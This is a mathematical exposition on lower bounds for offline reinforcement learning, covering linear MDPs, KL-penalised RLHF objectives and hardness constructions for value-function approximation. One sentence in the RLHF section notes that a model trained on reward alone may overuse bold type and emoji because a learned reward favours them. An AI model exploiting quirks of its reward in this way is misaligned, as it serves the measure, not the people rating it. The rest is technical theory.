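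The proof had a gap because it treated the estimates of the next step's values as independent of the trajectories used in the regression, although the algorithm computes those estimates from the same trajectories. Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found this gap and closed it by comparing the estimated values with the true optimal values, which do not depend on the data. The remaining difference is small once there are enough trajectories, if the data cover every direction in feature space. With variance weights, their algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

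The matching lower bound adds little to the one-state result. Yin and colleagues use two states, and the next state is equally likely to be either one, whatever the action. The mean reward is $\pm1/\sqrt6$ depending on the state, plus the same hidden term as before, with $d-2$ drugs. The next value therefore has variance $1/6$ in both states at every step before the last. All records at a step have the same weight, so we cannot tell from the bound whether unequal weights are necessary. The inverse matrix in their proof also understates the uncertainty about raising all the drugs, and adding more records without changes again fixes this.

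### Putting the signs into the transitions

In both of these families, actions don't affect the next state, so each step is a separate bandit and an algorithm that ignored transitions would do just as well. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) also uses the same transitions in all its hard instances. Rewards have mean $1/2$, except for a small bump in one of many separate regions of a continuous action space.

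Hiding the rewards affects how the lower bound depends on the horizon $H$. With $K$ trajectories, the families with hidden rewards give a loss of order $d\sqrt d\,H/\sqrt K$. For MDPs with finitely many states, the optimal rate grows as $H^{3/2}$. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives this power both when the data cover all states and actions and when they cover only the best policy.

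Combining the drug example with the slow exits in Wu and colleagues' hard instances recovers the missing $\sqrt H$. The process starts in a decision state and leaves it with probability $1/H$ per step, whatever the action. When it leaves, it enters a good state with probability $\frac12+x\langle a,u_h\rangle$ and a bad state otherwise. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step until the end, and the other states give no reward. Two extra features, one for the good state and one for the bad state, make this a linear MDP.

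In the first half of the episode, the process is still in the decision state with probability at least $1/e$, and the good state is worth at least $H/2$ on entry. The local losses for one sign therefore add up to at least

$$2x\cdot\frac1e\cdot\frac1H\cdot\frac H2=\frac xe$$

on two neighbours. Suppose the behaviour policy changes nothing half the time and otherwise raises one drug at random. At most about $K/(2dH)$ exits then bear on any one sign. Each exit contributes about $8x^2$ to the KL divergence, which reaches $1/2$ at $x=\sqrt{dH/(8K)}$. With $dH/2$ signs, Assouad's lemma gives a loss of at least about

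$$\frac{dH}{4}\cdot\frac xe\cdot\frac12\ \approx\ \frac{(dH)^{3/2}}{62\sqrt K}$$

for $K\ge2d^3H$, which keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1.

The next value now has variance of order $H$ in the decision state, because a rare exit changes the future reward by order $H$. As in MDPs with finitely many states, basing the penalty on this variance instead of the full range of values reduces the upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$, from order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$ to $(dH)^{3/2}/\sqrt K$, the same order as the lower bound.

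## Adapting the construction to objectives with a KL penalty

The bounds proved so far measure a policy's loss by its rewards alone. But developers who fine-tune language models usually maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The state is a prompt, the action is a response, and the reward comes from human ratings. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain that the penalty is there because ratings cover only a tiny fraction of possible conversations, and a model trained on reward alone may, for example, overuse bold type and emoji because the learned reward happens to favour them.

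With several states, the penalised objective introduced earlier becomes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\,a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where the reference policy $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty and a large $\eta$ a weak one. The theory below assumes that the reference policy is also the behaviour policy: the model writes the responses in the dataset and people rate them.

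### The best policy and the loss

With $Z(s)=\sum_a\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta r(s,a)}$, the earlier formula for the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta r(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s[\log Z(s)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

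The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second vanishes only for $\pi=\pi^*$. The suboptimality of any policy is therefore exactly $\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)]$.

The proof now involves two KL divergences. The policy divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ compares distributions over actions and measures the loss. The dataset divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\theta'})$ compares distributions of records and measures how easily two instances can be told apart from the data. The hard instances should have a large policy divergence and a small dataset divergence.

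A policy can have a small loss under this objective and still collect noticeably less than the highest possible reward. Suppose two responses have rewards 0.6 and 0.5, the reference policy picks each half the time, and $\eta=10$. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has zero loss, but it picks the better response with probability only 0.73, so it collects 0.027 less reward than always picking that response. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with a fast rate for the penalised objective may not be optimal for plain reward.

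### Why the loss can fall as 1/n

Suppose a learner estimates the rewards as $\hat r$ and plugs them into the formula for the best policy. For small errors, the loss is approximately

$$\frac\eta2\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi^*}\big(\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The loss depends on the variance of the reward error because adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged. With two equally good responses, a uniform reference policy and $\eta=10$, a learner that overestimates one reward by 0.02 picks that response with probability 0.55 and loses 0.0005. Halving the overestimate cuts the loss to a quarter.

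The penalty curves the objective around its maximum, so a small step away from the best policy lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the step. The squared error of an average of $k$ rewards falls as $1/k$, which gives the $1/n$ rate. Without the penalty, a small error in the estimated rewards can switch the policy entirely from one action to another, and the loss can be as large as the error.

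The approximation fails when $\eta$ times the error is much larger than 1. The learned policy then puts almost all its probability on one action, and the loss is again proportional to the gap in rewards.

### The rates for strong and weak penalties

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* determines the minimax risk for $S$ states and $A$ actions, up to logarithmic factors:

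$$\text{risk}\ \approx\ \begin{cases}\dfrac{\eta\,SAC^*}{n}&\text{if } n \text{ is large compared with } \eta^2SAC^*,\\[2ex]\sqrt{\dfrac{SAC^*}{n}}&\text{if } n \text{ is smaller.}\end{cases}$$

$C^*$ is an upper limit on the ratio $\pi^*(a\mid s)/\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$. Both expressions equal $1/\eta$ at $n=\eta^2SAC^*$. With one prompt, 100 responses, $C^*=4$ and $\eta=10$, they both equal 0.1 at 40,000 records. With 100 times as many records, the $1/n$ expression gives 0.001. Whether a penalty counts as strong therefore depends on the size of the dataset, because for any fixed $\eta$ the $1/n$ rate applies once there are enough records.

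The same pessimistic algorithm attains both rates. It subtracts $\sqrt{4\log(2SA/\delta)/N(s,a)}$ from each average reward, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, and plugs the result into the formula for the best policy. Zhao and colleagues had bounded the loss by $\eta$ times the average squared error under a policy somewhere between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, which the data might cover poorly. If the learner underestimates every reward, moving from $\pi^*$ towards $\hat\pi$ takes probability away from the actions with the largest errors. The average squared error is then largest under $\pi^*$ itself, and

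$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]\ \lesssim\ \eta\sum_{s,a}\frac{\rho(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)}{n\,\rho(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,SAC^*}{n}.$$

For a weak penalty, the usual pessimism argument bounds the loss by the average error, not its square. The resulting bound is $\sqrt{C^*/n}\,\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{\rho(s)\pi^*(a\mid s)}$, which is at most $\sqrt{SAC^*/n}$. It reaches this maximum only if the best policy spreads its probability evenly over all actions, so a matching lower bound needs instances with many good actions.

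In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved the first lower bound of the $1/n$ type. For $S$ prompts with two responses each, the bound is of order $\eta S/n$, or $\sqrt{S/n}$ when the penalty is weak. It holds for $\eta>4$ and target losses below 1/256. It has no coverage factor and applies even to learners that choose their own actions.

In early 2025, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* added the factor $C^*$ to both rates, for $\eta>4\log2$ and $2<C^*\le e^{\eta/4}$. Its upper bound was the first $1/n$ guarantee that required the data to cover only the best policy. For finitely many states and actions, this bound is of order $\eta S^2A^2C^*/n$, which exceeds the lower bound $\eta SC^*/n$ by a factor of $SA^2$. The 2026 analysis closed this gap by reducing the upper bound by a factor of $SA$ and raising the lower bound by a factor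 of $A$.

$C^*$ must have an upper limit in terms of $\eta$, because with rewards between 0 and 1 the ratio $\pi^*/\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$ cannot exceed $e^\eta$. The theorems assume the stricter condition $C^*\le e^{\eta/4}$. At $\eta=10$, this condition allows values up to about 12, while the largest possible ratio is about 22,000.

### Two actions per state

The 2025 proof uses Assouad's lemma on a cube with one sign per state. In every state, the reference policy takes an uncertain action with probability $1/C$ and a safe action otherwise. The uncertain action has mean reward $\frac12+\theta_s\Delta$, and the safe one has mean reward $\frac12-\frac1\eta\log(C-1)$. The lower reward of the safe action exactly offsets the reference policy's preference for it, so the best policy takes the uncertain action with probability

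$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\theta_s\Delta}},$$

which is close to one half when $\eta\Delta$ is small. All coverage ratios are at most $C$.

If two instances differ only in $\theta_s$, the policy with the smallest total loss on them takes each action in state $s$ half the time. Its two losses in that state, before weighting by the frequency $1/S$ of the state, add up to

$$\frac2\eta\log\cosh\frac{\eta\Delta}2\ \approx\ \begin{cases}\eta\Delta^2/4&\text{if }\eta\Delta\text{ is small},\\ \Delta&\text{if }\eta\Delta\text{ is large}.\end{cases}$$

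A single formula therefore yields both rates. No rounding is necessary, because the inequality holds for every randomised policy.

The dataset divergence is the same as for the one-step problem without a penalty, about $8n\Delta^2/(SC)$, but the best gap is different. When the loss is proportional to $\Delta$, the best choice with Pinsker's inequality is a dataset divergence of 1/2. Here the loss is proportional to $\Delta^2$, which favours a larger gap. Maximising

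$$\frac{\eta\Delta^2}8\Big(1-2\Delta\sqrt{\frac n{SC}}\Big)$$

gives $\Delta=\frac13\sqrt{SC/n}$, a dataset divergence of 8/9 and a lower bound of about $\eta SC/(216\,n)$. The published proof sets $\Delta=\sqrt{SC/n}$ and uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which results in a constant about 31 times smaller.

In the earlier hospital example, with $S=100$, $C=4$ and 40,000 records, the bound was 0.0062 without a penalty. With a KL penalty and $\eta=10$, it is 0.00046. With 4 million records, the bound is 0.00062 without the penalty and 0.0000046 with it.

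### Many actions under a strong penalty

Obtaining the factor $A$ requires uncertainty about many actions at once. The construction has one state, $A$ actions and a uniform reference policy. Half of the actions have mean reward $\frac12+\theta_i\Delta$ with unknown signs $\theta_i$, and the others have the known reward $\frac12$.

Half the actions have known rewards because only differences between rewards affect which policy is best. If every action's reward were uncertain, the corner with only plus signs and the corner with only minus signs would have the same best policy, so confusing them would not make the learned policy any worse.

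As noted earlier, the loss under a KL penalty does not split into one term per action. A bound on pairs of corners gets around this. For two corners that differ in $h$ signs, the policy with the smallest total loss is the one that would be best for the average of the two reward functions. This average is wrong by $\Delta$ on $h$ actions, and by the variance formula the two losses add up to at least about

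$$\eta\Delta^2\,\frac hA\Big(1-\frac hA\Big)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta\Delta^2h}{2A}.$$

Let $\hat\theta$ be the corner on which the learned policy has the smallest loss. If $\hat\theta$ has $h$ wrong signs, the loss on the true corner is at least half of this sum, or $\eta\Delta^2h/(4A)$, which is $\eta\Delta^2/(4A)$ per misjudged action.

The textbook version of Assouad's lemma bounds the number of wrong signs. About $n/A$ records bear on each sign, so $\Delta=\frac13\sqrt{A/n}$ keeps the dataset divergence between neighbours near 8/9. With $A/2$ signs, at least $A/12$ are wrong on average at the worst corner, and the loss is at least about

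$$\frac A{12}\cdot\frac{\eta\Delta^2}{4A}=\frac{\eta A}{432\,n}.$$

If only one action were uncertain, the same calculation would give a bound of order $\eta/n$, because the best policy assigns a single action a probability of only about $1/A$.

To include the number of states $S$ and a coverage limit $C$, let the reference policy take a safe action with probability $1-1/C$ in each state and divide the remaining probability equally among $A$ uncertain actions. The safe action again has reward $\frac12-\frac1\eta\log(C-1)$. The best policy takes the safe action about half the time, so this action replaces the known half of the actions. Each uncertain action now has $n/(SAC)$ records on average, and the bound becomes about $\eta SAC/(432\,n)$. The condition $n\ge\eta^2SAC/2$ keeps $\eta\Delta$ below 0.48, so no coverage ratio exceeds $C$.

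*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* outlines this argument and mentions that either Assouad's or Fano's method can finish it. The formal proof uses Fano's method on a packing, with a gap smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log A}$, so the bound in the published theorem has an extra $\log A$ in the denominator. Assouad's lemma avoids this extra $\log A$.

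### Why changing one action is not enough under a weak penalty

When the penalty is weak, the loss is close to the plain loss in reward, but the hard instances for ordinary bandits give a lower bound of only $\sqrt{SC^*/n}$, regardless of the number of actions. In these instances, a single uncertain action is uniquely optimal and the optimal policy almost always takes it, so $C^*$ is about the reciprocal of this action's probability under $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$. With one state, the dataset has about $n/C^*$ records of this action, so a reward gap can go undetected only if it is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/n}$.

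This link between $C^*$ and the number of records fails when several actions are equally good. Always taking one of them is optimal without a penalty, but under even a weak penalty the best policy spreads over all of them in proportion to $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$. If 50 of 100 actions are good and the reference policy is uniform, the best policy takes each good action with probability 1/50. Then $C^*=2$, although each action has only $n/100$ records.

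But several good actions also make the problem easier, because finding one of them is nearly enough. The standard methods require instances on which no single policy does well, and a policy that takes an action shared by two instances' sets of good actions loses almost nothing on either. Each method therefore runs into trouble if a third of the actions are good, say:

- Neighbours in a hypercube share nearly all their good actions, so $\beta$ is close to zero in Assouad's lemma.
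- Le Cam's method can compare two instances with no good action in common. They differ in two thirds of the actions, so most records help to tell them apart, and the bound is only of order $1/\sqrt n$.
- Fano's method needs many instances, no two of which share a good action. Only three such sets fit among the available actions.

### Swapping a good action for a bad one

The replacement starts with a bandit without a penalty, with $A$ actions, uniform logging and standard normal noise. Exactly $K$ actions are bad, with mean reward $\frac12-\Delta$, and the others are good, with mean reward $\frac12+\Delta$. The family contains one instance for each of the $\binom AK$ ways to choose the bad actions. Flipping the sign of $\Delta$ for one action would change the number of bad actions, so the smallest change within the family is a swap, in which a good action $i$ becomes bad and a bad action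 $j$ becomes good.

Let $P$ be the distribution of the dataset before the swap and $Q$ the one after it. The two differ only in the rewards of actions $i$ and $j$, and the dataset divergence is $4n\Delta^2/A$. Let $L=\log(P/Q)$ be the log-likelihood ratio. For every event $E$ and every threshold $\gamma$,

$$P(E)\ \le\ e^{\gamma}\,Q(E)+P(L>\gamma),$$

because $P$ has at most $e^\gamma$ times the density of $Q$ wherever $L\le\gamma$. Now let $E$ be the event that the algorithm picks action $i$. If the algorithm often picks $i$ when it is good, it must also pick $i$ fairly often when it is bad.

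Total variation distance cannot show this. With 100 actions, an algorithm may pick any particular one with a probability of only about 0.01, and a total variation distance of 0.5 allows that probability to drop to zero after the swap. The inequality above compares ratios, so it remains useful for rare events. In return, $P(L>\gamma)$ has to be well below $1/A$. The proof ensures this by choosing $\Delta=\sqrt{A/(n\log A)}$, and the result is

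$$Q(\text{picks }i)\ \ge\ \kappa\,P(\text{picks }i)-\text{a negligible term}$$

with a constant $\kappa>0$.

The last step adds up this inequality over all possible swaps. Let $b$ be the probability of picking a bad action, averaged over the family. An instance in which $i$ is bad can come from $A-K$ different swaps, one for each good action that could have been exchanged with $i$. An instance in which $i$ is good can lead to $K$ different swaps. The sum is therefore

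$$(A-K)\,b\ \gtrsim\ \kappa\,K\,(1-b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\kappa K}{A-K+\kappa K}\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa K}A.$$

Suppose there are five actions, three of them bad. The family has 10 instances, each labeled by its two good actions. Action 3 is bad in the instance $\{1,2\}$, and swapping it with action 1 or action 2 gives $\{2,3\}$ or $\{1,3\}$, so picking action 3 in $\{1,2\}$ appears in two inequalities. Action 3 is good in $\{1,3\}$, and swapping it with one of the three bad actions gives $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,4\}$ or $\{1,5\}$, so picking action 3 in $\{1,3\}$ appears in three inequalities. Action 3 is bad in six instances and good in four, and both ways of counting give $6\times2=4\times3=12$ inequalities. For all five actions, there are 60 inequalities.

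If the data carried no information, $\kappa$ would be 1 and the inequality would give $b\ge3/5$, which is the error rate of a random guess. With $\kappa=1/2$, the algorithm still picks a bad action at least 43% of the time on average.

A bad action costs $2\Delta$, so for some instance the expected loss is at least of order

$$\frac KA\,\Delta=\frac K{\sqrt{An\log A}}.$$

Picking the action with the highest average reward in the dataset attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. By symmetry, this rule picks bad actions with a total probability of at most $K/A$. Gaps up to order $\sqrt{A/n}$ therefore add at most about $K/\sqrt{An}$ to the loss, and larger gaps are detectable from the data.

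### How many actions should be bad

For the penalised problem with a uniform reference policy, $C^*$ is close to $A/(A-K)$. In terms of $C^*$, and leaving out the logarithm, the bound is

$$\frac K{\sqrt{An}}=\sqrt{\frac{C^*}n}\cdot\frac{K\sqrt{A-K}}A.$$

More bad actions make mistakes more likely but also increase $C^*$. The last factor is largest at $K=2A/3$, where it is about $0.38\sqrt A$. The table shows this factor for 99 actions.

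| Bad actions $K$ | $C^*$ | Bound divided by $\sqrt{C^*/n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.1 |
| 33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 66 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 90 | 11 | 2.7 |
| 98 | 99 | 0.99 |

With 98 bad actions, there is only one good action, and the bound has no factor $\sqrt A$. The family with 66 bad actions has a $C^*$ of only 3, but adding a safe action with most of the reference probability can raise $C^*$ to any larger value the theorem allows. The other actions then have proportionally fewer records, so the bound grows as $\sqrt{C^*}$. Spreading the records over $S$ states multiplies the bound by $\sqrt S$.

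Any constant fraction of bad actions gives the same rate. The formal proof makes half of the uncertain actions bad, which lowers the factor by only 8%. This simplifies the count because, for each action, the instances in which it is good match one to one with those in which it is bad.

It remains to lower-bound the loss from picking bad actions under the penalised objective. Grouping the actions into good and bad ones can only reduce the KL divergence between the learned and best policies, so the loss is at least $1/\eta$ times the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, whose parameters are the two policies' probabilities of picking a bad action. The counting argument keeps the learned policy's probability above $e^{-9}$ on some instance, while the best policy's probability is $2/(2+e^{\eta\Delta})$, which is almost zero when $\eta\Delta\ge24$. The divergence is then at least $e^{-9}\eta\Delta/2$,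 so the loss is at least of order $\Delta$.

The constants are very small, and they restrict the theorem's range. It assumes $4<C^*\le e^{\eta/2}$ and

$$10\,SAC^*\log A\ \le\ n\ \le\ \frac{\eta^2SAC^*}{3456\log A}.$$

No $n$ satisfies both conditions unless $\eta$ is at least about $186\log A$, which is 856 for 100 actions. For smaller $\eta$, we can use the strong-penalty theorem. At the smallest $n$ it covers, it gives a lower bound of order $1/\eta$ on the loss. The same bound holds for smaller datasets because an algorithm given more records can discard the extra ones. In this range of $\eta$, $1/\eta$ is within a logarithmic factor of a constant, and the reference policy never loses more than 1.

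### Other penalties and learners that collect data

The coverage factor depends on the choice of penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* also studies penalties, such as the chi-squared divergence, that rise more steeply than the KL penalty when a policy favours actions that the reference policy rarely takes. With these penalties and a fixed number of actions, the upper and lower bounds match at order $\eta S/n$ without any coverage condition, and an algorithm can attain this rate without pessimism. In its simulations with two actions, the loss fell roughly as $1/n$ under both penalties, but poorer coverage increased the loss only under the KL penalty. For the KL divergence in the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under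 Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that the number of records needed also grows as $1/\varepsilon$ if the data cover the best policy.

The same two regimes appear when the learner chooses its own actions. Ji and colleagues found that over $T$ rounds with $A$ actions, the total penalised loss is of order $\eta A$ up to powers of $\log T$ if $\eta\le\sqrt{T/A}$, and of order $\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithms if $\eta$ is larger. Dividing by $T$ gives per-round losses of $\eta A/T$ and $\sqrt{A/T}$, which are the offline rates for one state without the factor $C^*$.

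## Harder cases that arise from approximating value functions

The hypercube proofs so far assume either a table of states or a linear model of rewards and transitions. In these proofs, learning is slow because outcomes are noisy, and the number of records needed grows polynomially with the number of states or features, the horizon and the coverage coefficient. Often, however, a learner knows only a class of candidate value functions that contains the right one. Under this weaker assumption, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, or without limit as the number of states grows.

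### Realizability and completeness

Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and let $Q^*$ be the same quantity for the best policy. A class $\mathcal F$ of functions satisfies realizability if it contains $Q^*$ when the goal is to find a good policy, or $Q^\pi$ when the goal is to evaluate $\pi$. Ideally, the number of records needed would then depend on $\log|\mathcal F|$ and not on the number of states.

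A common algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, starts with some $f$ in the class and uses regression to estimate its Bellman backup,

$$(\mathcal Tf)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big].$$

The regression estimate of $\mathcal Tf$ replaces $f$, and the process repeats. The class satisfies Bellman completeness if $\mathcal Tf\in\mathcal F$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$. Without completeness, the regression may have to fit a function outside the class, and the resulting error enters the target of the next regression. A realizable class stays realizable when functions are added, but adding even one function can break completeness, because the class may not contain that function's backup. Linear MDPs satisfy completeness because the backup of any function is linear in the features.

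### An error that grows at every step

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) studied how many records it takes to estimate the value of a given policy. They assumed that $Q^\pi$ is linear in $d$ known features for every policy $\pi$, and that the features in the data are spread as evenly as possible. Even so, estimating the value can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records.

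The instance has $H$ steps, each with $k=d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state at the next step, and the second leads to the ordinary state with the same number at the next step. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. The process starts in a special state, so it visits only special states under any policy.

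Ordinary states give no reward until the last step, when they give $+1$ or $-1$ with mean $r_0$. The special state gives $r_0(\sqrt k-1)k^{(H-h)/2}$ at step $h<H$ and $r_0\sqrt k$ at the last step. Adding up these rewards shows that, for every policy,

$$Q_h(\text{ordinary, first action})=r_0\,k^{(H-h)/2},\qquad Q_h(\text{special})=r_0\,k^{(H-h+1)/2}.$$

Each action in each ordinary state has its own unit vector as its features. The special state has the features $(e_1+\dots+e_k)/\sqrt k$, where $e_1,\dots,e_k$ are the unit vectors for the first action in each of the $k$ ordinary states. A linear function's value at the special state is therefore the sum of $k$ equal values divided by $\sqrt k$, which gives the required factor of $\sqrt k$.

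The data cover all ordinary states and both actions equally but never include a special state. With $d=8$, the value of the special state doubles with each step back from the end, growing from $2r_0$ to $1{,}024\,r_0$ over ten steps. If $r_0=1/1{,}024$, every policy has value 1, and if $r_0=0$, every policy has value 0. Only the last-step rewards distinguish these two cases, with a mean of 0.00098 in the first and 0 in the second. Each last-step record adds about $r_0^2/2$ to the KL divergence, which therefore reaches $1/2$ after about a million of them. With 20 steps, reaching $1/2$ takes about $10^{12}$ such records, although the problem has only 100 states.

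The same instance makes learning a policy hard. Suppose the first decision is between taking a guaranteed reward of $1/2$ and entering the instance. Any policy's losses for the two values of $r_0$ add up to $1/2$. Le Cam's two-point method with $\mathrm{TV}\le1/2$ then gives an expected loss of at least $1/8$ for at least one value of $r_0$.

In the earlier drug example, the learner also had to predict the effect of combinations missing from the data, but the errors from different steps only added up. Here each step multiplies the error by $\sqrt k$. A linear MDP cannot contain such a special state, because the state's transition probabilities would have to be $1/\sqrt k$ times the sum of $k$ distributions, and so would sum to $\sqrt k$ instead of 1.

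Completeness also fails. Suppose the current estimate for the next special state is $v$. Backing up this estimate assigns $v$ to the first action in each ordinary state and $v$ plus a reward to the special state. The result is linear only if $\sqrt k\,v=v+\text{reward}$, which holds only for the correct $v$. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem as aliasing, where two value functions agree on the recorded data but disagree on unseen states, and backward induction cannot detect the disagreement.

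### Data that cover too much

The special states never appear in the data, so the ordinary coverage coefficient $C^*$ is infinite in this instance, and assuming good coverage would rule the instance out. Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured in 2019 that good coverage and realizability together are still not enough for sample-efficient learning. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

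The coverage condition, concentrability, bounds the ratio of every policy's state-action distribution at every time step to the data distribution. In the hard instances this ratio is at most 16, and a class of only two functions contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy.

The process has one real decision, in the starting state. The first action leads to a state $W$ with a known reward of $3\gamma/8$ per step. The second leads to a random "planted" state, one of a hidden subset of a large group of $N$ intermediate states. Planted states lead to $X$ or $Y$, and unplanted states lead to $Z$ or $Y$. The process then stays in the final state it reaches. $X$ gives a reward of 1 per step and $Y$ gives none. No policy can reach an unplanted state.

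| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of the intermediate states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of $X$ from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of $Z$ from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in $Z$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average probabilities of $X$, $Y$, $Z$ over all intermediate states | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of every intermediate state, in units of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |

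The first action is best in family 1, and the second is best in family 2. Each family has one instance for every possible planted set of the given size. All instances in a family share a value function because planted and unplanted states have the same value.

Half of the records start from a uniformly random intermediate state. The rest start from $W$, $X$, $Y$ or the starting state. None starts from $Z$, so its reward never appears in the data. The share of intermediate transitions that lead to $X$ is $1/8$ in both families. If the data left out the unplanted states, this share would be $1/4$ in one family and $1/2$ in the other, and a few dozen records would be enough to tell the families apart. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. Irrelevant records add nothing to the KL divergence in a hypercube, but here they make the relevant records hard to pick out.

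Repeated states can reveal the answer. A record of the second action in the starting state shows a planted state. If another record shows where the process went from that state, the pair is evidence about the probability of $X$. A dataset of $n$ records contains about $n^2/(32N)$ such pairs. With a million intermediate states, that is about 0.03 pairs for 1,000 records and about 20 for 25,000. These families therefore require at most on the order of $\sqrt N$ records, but $N$ can be arbitrarily large.

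### Comparing mixtures instead of neighbours

Hypercube proofs add up KL divergences between single instances, but here any two instances from different families are easy to tell apart. If we take one instance from each family, with the smaller planted set contained in the larger, fifty records reduce the overlap $1-\mathrm{TV}$ of the dataset distributions to less than 0.02, regardless of $N$. The KL divergence is infinite because some states lead to $X$ in one instance but never in the other.

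The learner's difficulty is that it does not know the planted set. The proof therefore compares $\overline P_1$, the dataset distribution averaged over all planted sets in family 1, with the corresponding average $\overline P_2$ for family 2. The two-point argument still works because the worst instance in a family is at least as bad as the average one. A wrong first action costs $\gamma^2/(8(1-\gamma))$, so some instance has an expected loss of at least

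$$\frac{\gamma^2}{16(1-\gamma)}\Big(1-\mathrm{TV}\big(\overline P_1,\overline P_2\big)\Big).$$

To bound the total variation distance, Foster and colleagues compare both mixtures with a reference distribution $P_0$, under which every intermediate state leads to $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ with probabilities $1/8$, $1/2$ and $3/8$. The chi-squared formula for mixtures then gives

$$1+\chi^2\big(\overline P_i\,\|\,P_0\big)=\mathbb E_{I,I'}\bigg[\Big(1+c_i\Big(\frac{|I\cap I'|}{q_i^2N}-1\Big)\Big)^n\bigg],$$

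where $I$ and $I'$ are two independent random planted sets, $q_i$ is the planted share, and $c_1=3/8$ and $c_2=7/48$. On average, the two sets have exactly $q_i^2N$ states in common. The relative deviation from this average is typically of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the $n$th power stays close to 1 while $n$ is small compared with $\sqrt N$.

The published proof treats typical and unusually large overlaps separately and obtains $\mathrm{TV}\le1/2$ for $n\le N^{1/3}/20$. For a million intermediate states, this covers only five records. Bounding $(1+x)^n$ by $e^{nx}$ and applying Hoeffding's lemma, which also holds for sampling without replacement, is shorter and gives

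$$\chi^2\big(\overline P_i\,\|\,P_0\big)\ \le\ e^{0.18\,n^2/N}-1.$$

Since $\mathrm{TV}(\overline P_1,\overline P_2)$ is at most the average of the two values of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, it stays below $1/2$ for all $n\le\sqrt N$, which means up to 1,000 records in the example. Repeated states reveal the answer when $n$ reaches the same order. With $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible total reward is 100 and the expected loss is at least 3. A learner that could act would find the answer by trying the second action only a few dozen times.

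### Are these instances contrived?

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that the data in these proofs arise "somewhat unnaturally". The data include states that no policy can reach. In a second theorem, Foster and colleagues use only states that policies can reach, but the data come from only the first two steps of each episode. The bound is also weaker. It is the smallest of three terms, one of which is $2^{C/32}$, where $C\ge64$ is the concentrability limit. This term is 4 at $C=64$ and reaches about a million only at $C=640$.

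The families must also be closely balanced. If the share of transitions to $X$ differed between them by one percentage point, a few thousand records would be enough to tell them apart, regardless of the number of states.

Jia and colleagues answer the objection about the data by considering whole trajectories from a single behaviour policy. They show that evaluating another policy can still require a number of trajectories exponential in $H$, even with two actions, a class of two functions and a coverage coefficient of order $H^3$.

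The analysis relies on state aggregation. If every function in the class gives two states the same values, and each state appears at most once in the data, the learner cannot tell whether the states behave alike. It can only estimate the average behaviour of the group they belong to, weighted by how often each kind of state appears in the data. The aggregated concentrability coefficient compares how often the evaluated policy would visit a set of groups in this averaged model with how often the data contain those groups with the policy's action. It is the largest ratio of the first to the second, taken over sets that the policy would visit with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

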